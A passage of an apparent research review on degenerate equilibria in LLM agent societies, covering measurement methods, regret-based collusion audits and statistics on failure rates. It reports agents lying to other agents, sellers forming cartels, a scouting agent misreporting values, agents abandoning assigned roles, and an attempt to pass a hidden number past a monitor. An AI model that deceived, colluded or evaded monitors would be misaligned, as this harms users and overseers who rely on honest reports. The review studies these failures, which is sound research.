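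satisfaction = 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if it is higher.

Everyone is fully satisfied if each district has 25 residents. But crowding lowers satisfaction less than emptiness does, so residents of thinly populated districts have a reason to leave. Suppose one district has 21 residents and another has 29. A resident who moves from the first to the second raises its satisfaction from 0.84 to 0.90. The 20 neighbours it leaves behind drop from 0.84 to 0.80, and its 29 new neighbours drop from 0.92 to 0.90. The town's total satisfaction falls by 1.32, and the remaining residents of the smaller district now have even more reason to leave.

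When all agents ran on o1-mini or o3-mini, two early reasoning models, total satisfaction settled at about 0.856 of the maximum. This is almost exactly what results if everyone crowds into seven districts and leaves two empty. Such a town is stuck because a resident who moved alone to an empty district would see their satisfaction fall from about 0.86 to 0.04. About 22 residents would have to move together to be better off.

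This arrangement meets all three tests. It persists because nobody gains by moving alone, it is inefficient, and nobody designed it, although Li and colleagues chose the satisfaction rule that makes it possible. The lowest possible total satisfaction is 105 out of a possible 225, which occurs when four districts are full and the other 25 residents are spread evenly over the remaining five. Measured from that minimum, the arrangement's welfare efficiency is about 0.73, a moderate shortfall.

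Towns of DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro agents avoided the trap and reached the best possible arrangement every time. More than half of Gemini's moves helped the town without benefiting the agent that moved. Li and colleagues see this as inherent altruism, but they had told all agents to consider the town's total satisfaction as well as their own. Gemini's percentages are also consistent with a total of only 13 moves, too few to conclude much about its character.

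In other towns, a public message board raised total satisfaction from 0.856 to 0.934 of the maximum with o1-mini but hardly changed it with o3-mini. The most popular message among o1-mini agents, with 1,981 likes, urged residents to keep densities balanced by staying where they were. This is good advice while the districts are nearly even, but it would keep a town stuck once two of them had emptied. Even selfish residents would maintain an equal distribution without such appeals, because moving from one district of 25 to another would lower a resident's satisfaction from 1 to 0.98.

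## How degenerate equilibria are detected

Researchers need several methods to detect a degenerate equilibrium, because no single measurement can show that a society is doing badly, that the pattern will last, and that the agents' own dynamics produced it. The same town can look good by one measure and bad by another. In Emergence World, the town without crime had the most confirmed lies, while the Gemini town had constant crime but kept all its residents alive.

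### Waste, inequality and survival

Welfare efficiency misses pure transfers, but a measure of inequality can reveal them. The most common one is the Gini coefficient. For n agents with incomes x₁ to xₙ and a mean income of m, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m).

Suppose two agents split a property 70 to 30. The differences between shares, over all ordered pairs, are 0, 40, 40 and 0, which add up to 80. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 50 = 400 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.2. The split's efficiency is 1. Universal defection in the public goods game has an efficiency of 0, but its Gini coefficient is also 0 because everyone is equally poor. A researcher who used only one of these measures would miss one of the two failures.

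The highest possible Gini coefficient depends on the number of agents. It is (n − 1)/n, reached when one agent owns everything, which is 0.9 for ten agents and 0.67 for three. Akkil and colleagues count only surviving agents, so the coefficients of their towns are hard to compare. The mixed town had three survivors, so its 0.59 was close to the maximum, while the Gemini town had ten, so its 0.51 was far below it. The coefficient also doesn't depend on how an agent became rich, so wealth from theft and wealth from invention count the same.

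Studies of shared resources usually combine several measures. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the five that come with GovSim, the fishing simulation: how long the resource survives, how often it survives, total gain, inequality and overuse. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses similar measures in a version of GovSim where five agents govern themselves for up to 12 rounds. Three of its eight models show why one measure is not enough:

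| Model | Rounds completed | Agents active at the end | Efficiency | Gini | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 5.0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 12.0 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 56% | 8% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's groups kept the resource and all their members, shared equally and never took too much, but they harvested 30 percent less than they could have. Qwen's groups often took more than the sustainable amount. This did them no harm within 12 rounds, though it might have in a longer game. Mistral Large 3's groups rarely overused the resource and nearly reached the last round, but on average only two of the five agents were still active by then.

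### Invasion tests

An invasion test can show whether a bad result persists. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, ran this test many thousands of times on a simulated network of 100 agents, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. A cooperator loses 1 point for every neighbour and gives that neighbour 3 points, while a cheater loses and gives nothing.

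In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, a newcomer replaces a randomly chosen agent at every step. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring agents that earn more, and copies its strategy. It also connects to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. Cavaliere and colleagues let a network of cooperators settle, added one cheater and waited until either the cheater's strategy had disappeared or everyone cheated. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q.

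Cooperation survived almost every invasion by cheaters over a wide range of q, but it usually collapsed above a threshold, which was lower when selection was stronger. Cavaliere and colleagues then ran the reverse test, with one cooperator in a network of cheaters. The cooperator's chance of taking over rose as q fell but never reached 100 percent, so a society that has lost cooperation may not regain it when earlier conditions return. Testing invasion in only one direction would not reveal this.

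The invasion must be repeated many times because chance strongly affects whether an invader spreads. In a population of 100, an invader with no advantage takes over about once in 100 attempts. An invader with a real advantage often dies out before it can spread, so one failed invasion is weak evidence that the population can resist it.

The result also depends on which invaders the researchers try and how many. A test with a single invader would show that the town with two empty districts is stuck, but not how large a group could free it. Ashery and colleagues measured the required group size directly in their naming experiments by adding more and more agents that refused to follow the convention.

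### Different starting mixtures

Restarting a society from different mixtures of strategies can reveal whether it has more than one attractor. If every start leads to the same mixture, the society probably has only one. Otherwise, the starting mixture or chance determines the outcome, and an average over many runs can be misleading.

Willis and colleagues report that an average of 40 percent of users ended up with collective strategies across 100 runs of the public goods game with groups of 4. Every run could have ended near 40 percent, or 40 runs could have ended with only collective users and 60 with none. The second possibility would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The reported error is 1 point, so the runs must have ended fairly close together.

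Willis and colleagues also measured how welfare depends on the mixture of selfish and collective strategies when agents don't imitate each other. For each model and game, they drew 200 random groups for every possible mixture at group sizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and calculated the average efficiency. A developer can use this sweep before release to find out how many selfish users a model's collective strategies can tolerate. In the public goods game, for instance, welfare under Claude's and GPT's strategies fell sharply when the collective share was around 40 percent.

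The sweep does not show which mixtures will last, since a mixture can produce high welfare and still give its members a reason to switch. To find out, researchers would have to compare what selfish and collective members earn in each mixture. Wherever selfish members earn more, payoff-biased imitation increases their share. The population can stabilize at a mixture where both earn the same, if a small increase in either group's share lowers that group's earnings relative to the other's.

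### Behavioural fingerprints

A strategy's response to other players helps to determine whether an invader can exploit it. Willis and colleagues recorded these responses in full for a game with four players and seven rounds. A strategy sees only how many of the other three players cooperated in each earlier round, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is thus one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and 4,096 before the seventh. The total is

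1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461.

They ran the strategy 30 times on each history, because some strategies choose partly at random, and recorded how often it cooperated. The resulting list of 5,461 numbers is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

Willis and colleagues compared fingerprints using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. One direction accounted for 61 percent of the variation and roughly matched how often a strategy cooperates. A second accounted for 9 percent and separated strategies that cooperate after others cooperate from those that cooperate after others defect.

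Fingerprints also show how much a user's instruction changes a model's behaviour. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time and its selfish ones 8 percent, compared with 39 and 14 percent for Gemini's. The distance between the average collective and average selfish fingerprints was twice the typical spread within a set for Claude and 0.9 times for Gemini.

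Three quarters of the numbers in a fingerprint concern the seventh round, so differences in earlier rounds have little effect on it. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' selfish strategies in the first six rounds of the public goods game, yet all three models had similar positions on the main direction. Complete fingerprints are also impractical for large groups, because with 64 players there would be about 69 billion histories before the seventh round alone. The method suits strategies written as code, which take little compute to run. An LLM agent that chose every move itself would need about 164,000 model calls for one fingerprint.

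### Neutral controls and lineages

A harmful trait can spread without selection, because rewriting alone can change strategies, as it may have done in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. A neutral control measures this drift. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes one for 20 agents that solve arithmetic problems. In the ordinary runs, rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replace agents that go bankrupt. The neutral runs have no money, and each round two random agents are replaced by rewritten copies of random agents' prompts.

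The control can considerably change the conclusion. In a market that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds, a gain of 57 percentage points. In the neutral control runs, it rose from 38 to 67 percent. That increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but if it was real, selection contributed only about 27 points of the gain in the market. The study compares the two sets of runs with each other, not just the beginning and end of one set.

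It also treats each run as one observation. Agents in the same run are related, so 20 agents that share a habit may have inherited it from one ancestor. Counting them as 20 independent cases would make chance differences look significant.

Lineage tracking records which founders the surviving agents descend from. Of the 20 original lineages, an average of 6.7 remained at the end of the neutral runs, so lineages disappear by chance alone. In the market that rewarded accuracy, 5.1 remained, even though it replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral runs. Fewer replacements should remove fewer lineages by chance, so the difference is larger than it seems. In a market that charged agents for the length of their answers, 1.3 lineages remained, with about two replacements per round.

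Such a sharp loss of lineages is strong evidence of selection, but it does not show which trait selection favoured. When the whole population descends from one founder, every peculiarity of that founder's prompt may have spread along with the useful part.

### Tracing who exploits whom

A signed interaction graph can show which agents live off which others, information that averages for a whole society don't provide. Arrows connect the agents, marked plus when one helps another and minus when one harms another. The data from *TerraLingua* are suitable because they identify the other agent and the amount in every gift or theft of energy.

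The amounts and directions matter more than the number of hostile acts. Two minus arrows could represent A taking 10 units from B and B taking 10 back, which leaves nobody better off, or A taking 10 each from B and C, which leaves A with 20 more. When the second pattern continues week after week, A is living off the others. Akkil and colleagues released their action logs, so researchers could draw such graphs for the Gemini town and find out whether the same agents kept profiting from crime.

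Some harm has no single victim, so it is not obvious where its arrow should point. An agent that overfishes a lake harms everyone a little, and an arsonist deprives the whole town of a building. A false message may also mislead readers who are not identified in the log.

Researchers increasingly use language models as observers to interpret agents' messages and notes. *TerraLingua* uses an observer called the AI Anthropologist, which reads the logs after a run has ended and labels the behaviour of individual agents, the organisation of groups and the development of the notes agents leave behind. The researchers developed its categories and rating scales on early runs, then kept them fixed to compare conditions. The agents never see the labels, so they cannot adjust their behaviour to obtain good ones. But fixed categories may fit badly if a later society invents a new form of exploitation,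 and the observer can misinterpret the logs.

### Auditing an LLM observer

Akkil and colleagues measured how often an LLM observer is wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions from their five towns, in batches of 50, and it flagged 81 as deception. They then checked every flag against the towns' records of payments, balances, votes and actions.

| Town | Flags | Confirmed as violations | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
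|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

Of the confirmed violations, 32 were false claims by begging agents that they had no credits left. In another case, an agent announced that a new article of the constitution was active although the town had rejected it. The 11 declared experiments were false claims that Claude agents spread on purpose to measure how other agents would react. Whether these experiments count as violations depends on the definition. Of the 64 flags that Akkil and colleagues could check, 50 (78 percent) were correct if the experiments are counted, compared with 61 percent if they are not.

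The errors also distorted the comparison between towns. The Claude and mixed towns had almost the same number of flags, but one had 18 confirmed violations and the other had 12. All 14 false alarms came from towns with crime. Some were honest complaints by agents about real thefts and fires that the classifier wrongly flagged as made up. A town without crime has no such complaints, so unchecked flags can make towns with crime look more dishonest than they are.

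Counting offers would have been even more misleading. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade favours for votes and five offers of bribes, but the records confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all five towns.

The audit could not determine how many lies the classifier missed, because Akkil and colleagues checked only the actions it had flagged. They acknowledge that the classifier received at most 300 characters of each action's details and that each failed request counted as 50 harmless actions. The classifier caught every punch, theft and fire, but these are much easier to recognise than lies. If one in a thousand unflagged actions was deceptive, it missed about 70 lies, more than the number confirmed. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would give an estimate, but at that rate the sample would need several thousand actions to contain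 more than a few lies.

### Regret-based audits for collusion

Prices are a more exact record than conversation. A colluding seller gives up the immediate profit it could make by undercutting its competitors, and this missed profit is called regret. In Fish and colleagues' market, a seller has a regret of 7.4 per period when both sellers charge the monopoly price, and none when both charge the Nash equilibrium price.

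*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed testing real pricing algorithms for regret. The audit uses one seller's data and does not require the algorithm's code. A seller can pass the audit regardless of what its competitors do.

There are two main ways to calculate regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret compares the profit from each price the seller used with what a different price would have earned on the same occasions. Suppose a competitor charges a high price half the time and a low price the other half, and the seller earns the following profits.

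| Seller's price | Profit when the competitor is expensive | Profit when the competitor is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 112 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 |

The seller charges 10 when its competitor's price is high and 5 when that price is low, for an average profit of 80. Always charging 5, 8 or 10 would have earned an average of 70, 76 or 65 respectively, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But charging 8 whenever it charged 10 would have earned 12 more half the time, so its calibrated regret is 6. This shows that the seller held back from undercutting its competitor.

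*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proved that this difference matters. In its example, one seller leads a competitor's learning algorithm to high prices for a substantial part of the time. Both sellers pass the weaker test while earning more than they would in any competitive equilibrium. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) likewise shows that algorithms without best-in-hindsight regret can sustain high prices, although the common ones it simulated settled on competitive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends that regulators require the stronger test.

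The refined audit works as follows:

1. Record the price the seller charged in each round, how much it sold, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price.
2. Use the algorithm's random choices to estimate sales at other prices. For a price it never tried, assume the highest sales the data allow, which are the sales at the next lower price it did try.
3. Calculate calibrated regret for every production cost that is plausible, and keep the lowest result.
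4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is below a set limit.

The third step gives sellers the benefit of the doubt because the auditor does not know their true costs, but this can let colluding sellers pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers that usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible.

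The audit may also need a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices, none above 1, the seller uses each price at least 5 percent of the time, the regret threshold is 0.05 and the accepted chance of error is 5 percent. The formula in the 2025 paper guarantees a reliable result after about 290 million rounds. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a shop that changes its prices once a day.

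A badly designed algorithm can also have high regret, because it misses chances to earn more. High regret therefore shows that a seller isn't responding competitively, but not that it is colluding. Where researchers can control the agents, they can force a price cut to help distinguish collusion from bad design.

### Early warning

It would be better to recognise a bad outcome before it happens. Akkil and colleagues report that their five towns had diverged within the first week, and they consider early prediction a realistic goal, but they did not test a predictor. Two of the towns had also died out by then, so their outcomes were already known.

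The number of early violations would also have failed as a warning sign, because the towns with more of them had more survivors. By the end of the seventh day, the classifier had flagged 23 violations of all kinds in the GPT-5-mini town, which ended with no survivors, 127 in the mixed town, which ended with three, and 249 in the Gemini town, which ended with ten.

Each town also had a different set of models, so an observer might have predicted its outcome from the models alone. Research on single agents supports this concern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) discusses a predictor that is given only the task. It scored 0.841, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, about as well as systems that track the agent's actions. A fair test for towns would therefore need many runs with the same models and different outcomes.

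Monitoring a run may not help much until late in the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty during a long research task was of limited use for predicting failure. *AgentForesight* (2026) tries to predict failures in teams of agents while they work, but such teams share one task and have no conflicting interests.

Cavaliere and colleagues tested early warnings of social collapse in a network of simple simulated agents. They drew on the study of tipping points, where a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a sudden change. As the risk of collapse grew, cheaters reached larger numbers and took longer to disappear. The ratio of helpful links between cooperators to exploitative links between cooperators and cheaters also fell. These signs all identified the danger accurately close to the collapse threshold, but only moderately well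 further away. The average number of links per agent was the most consistent sign overall, but when selection was weak it worked only near the threshold.

These results rest on thousands of deliberate invasions at each level of risk, which nobody could carry out in a working society. Slower recovery has also failed as a warning sign outside simulations. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slower recovery in hive temperature gave beekeepers no usable warning before a honey bee colony collapsed.

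## How often degenerate outcomes occur

Nobody can say how often agent societies end up in degenerate equilibria. Estimating a general rate requires a population of agent societies to sample from, and Lee and colleagues hold that no valid AI agent society exists yet. Experiments can only measure how often a bad outcome appears in one particular set-up, and the measured rates range from 0% to 100%.

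### Why no overall rate exists

Studies measure how often degenerate outcomes occur in different units, and the choice of unit can greatly change the rate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scouting task in which one agent sees the value of every cell on a map and reports these values to a second agent. The first agent's instructions put the team's score ahead of its own. It misreported at least one value in all eight runs, a rate of 100 percent, but only 72 of its 128 reports were false, a rate of 56 percent. Each run contains 16 reports, so even an agent that falsified one report in ten at random would misreport at least one value in about 81 percent of runs.

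The failure rate also depends on which transactions are counted. *BazaarBench* (2026) studies markets in which LLM agents trade on behalf of private individuals. With one model left out, failures affected 38.8 percent of completed transactions under the baseline instructions and 35.6 percent under adversarial ones. But the share of all agreed transactions that were completed without a failure fell from 30.7 to 21.7 percent, probably because more deals were never completed.

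Many rates also depend on the cut-off for counting an outcome as degenerate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 100 agents on a social network. When the starting network was slightly more clustered by opinion, the share of interaction between like-minded agents rose from 46 to 54 percent. A study that counted any share above 50 percent as an echo chamber would report this modest change as a jump from few cases to many.

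Researchers usually choose parameters that create a conflict, since they would learn little without one. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents each need ten hours on a shared processor. Only 20 cheap hours are available, and no agent can afford to finish at the later, higher price. An agent that completes a stage of its job can move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, two agents tended to help each other and shut out the third, which Huang and colleagues count as a monopolisation failure.

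At least one agent has to fail here whatever the others do. If the agents took turns, all three would finish the six-hour first stage, but the remaining two cheap hours would be too few for anyone's four-hour second stage. The alliance is unfair to the third agent, but it completes two jobs where the ordinary queue completes none, and the count of failures does not measure this gain.

A broad average depends on which situations and models it includes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took the 604 of 1,612 catalogued AI risks that involved strategic interaction and turned them into 1,535 short scenarios with two possible actions each. Fifteen models failed to choose the action with the highest total welfare 39 percent of the time. The failure rate was 53 percent in Prisoner's Dilemmas and 20 percent in coordination games, so a different mix of games would have produced a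 different average. Models also varied widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the best action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Each scenario tested a one-off choice, so the results cannot show whether a bad pattern would last.

### The study that comes closest to a count

Huang and colleagues tested 15 kinds of collective failure and repeated most experiments three to ten times per condition. The conference abstract, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that such behaviours emerge with "non-trivial frequency".

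In the collusion experiment, three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, they named a price and could send one another a short message. The cheapest seller made the sale, and tied sellers split the profit. A run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or the sale price stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with a plain prompt, none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona.

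Some of this collusion was open, although the study calls it tacit. In one run, the sellers agreed on a price of 15 in the first round and later wrote that they wanted to "avoid any unnecessary competition". Each earned 1.67 per round, while a seller that cut its price to 14 would have earned 4 in that round. None did, but the study did not force a price cut, so it is unclear whether fear of retaliation held them back. The criterion leaves out markets that stay at 13 or 14, well above cost, and includes markets that drift up from 11 to 13.

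In the conformity experiment, ten agents judged a false news story. Seven relied on popular sources that repeated the story, and three checked specialist sources that corrected it. After five rounds, the agent that summarised their views reached the wrong verdict in six of ten runs.

However, following the majority is not always harmful, so the rate of conformity does not measure the rate of harm. In a second experiment, a moderator chose between two remedies for a faulty phone, with four runs per condition. When seven of ten advisers backed the wrong remedy, moderators who initially favoured the right one switched in all four runs. When seven of ten advisers backed the right remedy, moderators who initially favoured the wrong one switched in three of four runs.

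The clearest result was about deference to authority. In a chain of five medical agents, one playing a senior doctor recommended the wrong treatment. The final plan did not follow this advice in any of ten runs. When the prompts of the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, the plan followed it in all ten.

Neither conformity nor deference of this kind is a degenerate social equilibrium. The news agents serve a single goal, like the teams that Lee and colleagues exclude, and the medical agents act only once, so no pattern can persist among them.

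In an experiment that fits the definition better, five agents share a server with a capacity of 20. If their requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/total)². When every agent asks for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for the maximum of 8, each gets 2, and none could get more by asking for less. The agents overloaded the server under all three prompts, including one that made avoiding overload the main goal. Huang and colleagues report the average loss of capacity, not the share of runs that settled into overload, so even these results don't show how often the degenerate outcome occurs.

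### Results for the six kinds of equilibrium

The table gives one result for each study. Not all of these outcomes meet every condition for a degenerate equilibrium.

| Kind | System | Runs | Bad outcome | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitism | Avida (Zaman and colleagues) | 50 | Parasites lasted to the end in 76% of runs | Not tested; people designed the parasites |
| Free-riding | GovSim fishery, GPT-4o (Piatti and colleagues) | 15 | Resource collapsed in 47% of runs | Selfish newcomer: 67% |
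| Free-riding | Public goods game with imitation (Willis and colleagues) | 100 per group size | Efficiency of 4% in groups of 64 | Groups of 4: 65% |
| Harmful norms | Bargaining with tags (Axtell and colleagues) | 4 | Unfair or wasteful in 3 of 4 runs | Starting conditions |
| Collusion | Two-product market (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | 90 per condition | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | Monitoring and penalties: 6% |
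| Collusion | Three sellers with messages (Huang and colleagues) | 15 | Collusion in 27% of runs | Prompt: from 0 to 3 of 5 runs |
| Collusion | Business simulations, Claude Fable 5 (Andon Labs) | 12 per model | Cartels in 75% of runs | Claude Opus 4.8: 33% |
| Deceptive markets | TruthMarketTwin (Lei and colleagues) | 5 per version | 17% of products advertised as high quality were counterfeit | Warrants: 4% |
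| Coercion or collapse | Emergence World (Akkil and colleagues) | 1 published per town | Fewer than half the agents survived in 3 of 5 towns | Model |

Averaging the rows would be meaningless because some give a share of runs, one a share of products and one a level of welfare. The last column is more useful because changing the group size, penalties, model or prompt often made a rare outcome common, or the reverse. A designer can therefore learn very little from a rate without knowing its conditions.

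### What a few runs can show

If a bad outcome has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Huang and colleagues saw no collusion in five runs with their second prompt, but the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. When an outcome appears in all n runs, the lower limit on its true rate is 0.05^(1/n) at the same confidence level.

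| Result | Example from Huang and colleagues | True rate (95% one-sided limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Collusion with the second prompt | Below 45% |
| 0 of 10 | Deference without the authority cue | Below 26% |
| 3 of 3 | Teams that left unattractive tasks undone | Above 37% |
| 8 of 8 | Misreporting by the scouting agent | Above 69% |
| 10 of 10 | Deference with the authority cue | Above 74% |

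If a researcher does only one run and it ends in a degenerate outcome, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such outcomes is above 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 runs with no degenerate outcomes.

Results in between are just as uncertain. The two-sided 95 percent interval for six wrong verdicts in ten runs is 26 to 88 percent. For four collusive runs in 15, it is 8 to 55 percent, and that calculation treats three different prompts as one.

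Comparisons between conditions face the same problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that the patient persona made collusion more likely, because three of five runs with it were collusive and none of the five with the second prompt were. If the three collusive runs were distributed at random among the ten, all three would fall under the patient persona one time in 12. But for the authority cue, the split was ten runs against none, which would occur by chance in that direction only about once in 185,000 cases, so ten runs per condition are enough when an effect is this large.

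These limits apply only to repeat runs of the same set-up. All 20 medical runs, ten with the authority cue and ten without, used the same clinical inputs and roles, so the result may not hold for a different patient or a differently worded prompt.

### Why reported rates may be too high or too low

Striking cases are more likely to be reported than ordinary ones. Lehman and colleagues collected surprising results from digital evolution by asking for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, and published 32 of them. Researchers whose programs behaved as expected had nothing to send, so the collection shows that surprises happen but not how often. Surprises can also be underreported, because most had never been published. Researchers had treated them as bugs and fixed them.

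Prompts can push agents towards the behaviour under study. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on unattractive tasks, a project succeeded only if three agents took on all three of its steps. When two steps offered very little reward, every team failed. But the prompts gave the agents an energetic, self-confident and reward-seeking persona, and more modest agents might have accepted those steps.

Even the layout of a prompt can change how often agents cooperate. Ye and colleagues told agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, either in plain prose or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. With 30 runs per condition, sampling error cannot explain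 the largest gaps. A researcher who tested only one layout could have reported either widespread cooperation or widespread defection, with a narrow margin of error.

The format in which agents saw the game's history, by contrast, made little difference, so researchers have to test which details affect the results rather than assume that they all do.

Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat what textbooks recommend, or notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues put their games into realistic stories and had another model read the reasoning of ten of the models they tested. It found signs of test awareness in 0.34 percent of cases, and in no more than 2 percent for any single model. Test awareness that models state in their reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this check would miss a model that recognised a test without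 writing so.

Simulations can miss bad behaviour if their design gives agents no opportunity for it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that agents may cheat only if they have private channels and prompts that give them a stake in the outcome. Short runs can also miss bad behaviour, since agents may need time to discover a form of exploitation that benefits them.

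Many studies rely on small or outdated models, and which way this biases the rates is unclear. Huang and colleagues tested whether two agents could pass a secret number past a monitor without agreeing on a code beforehand. The agents failed in all ten runs, but both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. In a simulated warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its assigned role in nine of ten runs to earn more, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

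However, more capable models do not always produce worse outcomes. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, the small Llama 3.2 3B chose the socially best action 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 63 percent, and Claude 4.5 Opus 87 percent. Rates also become hard to check when providers withdraw models, as happened with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

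### Whether LLM simulations are valid evidence

Much of the criticism of LLM simulations concerns their use as substitutes for people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, finds that researchers do too little to validate their simulations and argues that language models may make the problem worse because they are so hard to interpret. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that an agent can sound like a person without making decisions as a person would. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured variation found that simulated people varied less than real ones.

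*Too Human to Model* (2025) objects to using LLM agents to model societies at all. Traditional models make a mechanism visible by leaving out most details, but LLM agents add so much detail that the mechanism is hard to see. They are also still too artificial to explain what people do.

Defenders consider these problems solvable. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes five challenges as tractable and supports cautious use of simulations now in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) notes that models reproduce many human behaviours in clearly specified tasks, but how well they do so in more complex tasks is uncertain.

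The comparison with people matters less for research on agent societies. Lee and colleagues want to study these societies in their own right, and a cartel of Claude agents is still a cartel even if human sellers would have behaved differently. The low variation among simulated people is still a concern, because a population of near-identical agents may settle into a pattern that a more varied one would avoid, or the reverse. Sensitivity to prompts is as serious a problem here as in simulations of people.

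Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that all research methods are sensitive to design choices. They note that other fields routinely check for this sensitivity, while LLM simulation has no shared standard for doing so. They want stronger claims to have stronger checks. One sound example is enough to show that agents can collude, but a claim about how often "LLM agents" in general collude needs tests across several prompts, models and market conditions.

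Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such tests require many runs. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent takes 59 runs for each combination of prompt layout and model, so testing three layouts on four models would take 708 runs for a single set of market conditions. They therefore suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and stating which ones remain untested.

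## Whether selection favours exploitative AI agents

Exploitation that is rare among today's agents could still become common if exploitative agents multiplied faster than the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is likely. The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Applied to AI agents, it runs as follows:

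1. AI agents differ from one another.
2. People build new agents from existing ones, so traits persist.
3. Which agents people copy depends on success in competition.
4. Exploitative traits raise that success.
5. Populations of agents therefore drift towards exploitation.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) give a similar warning in *Evolvable AI*, drawing on biology and on decades of digital evolution, in which even very simple systems such as Tierra produced parasites.

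Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no malice but makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it does not depend on genetics, makes the argument exact. Let z be a trait, for instance 1 if an agent cheats and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the number of copies the agent leaves. The average of z then changes from one generation to the next by

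Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where a bar marks an average and Δz is the average difference between an agent and its copies. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes that happen during copying. Suppose half the agents cheat, and cheaters leave 1.2 copies each while honest agents leave 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of cheaters rises from 50 to 60 percent. If a tenth of the cheaters' copies turn out honest, the copying term is −0.06 and the share rises only to 54 percent.

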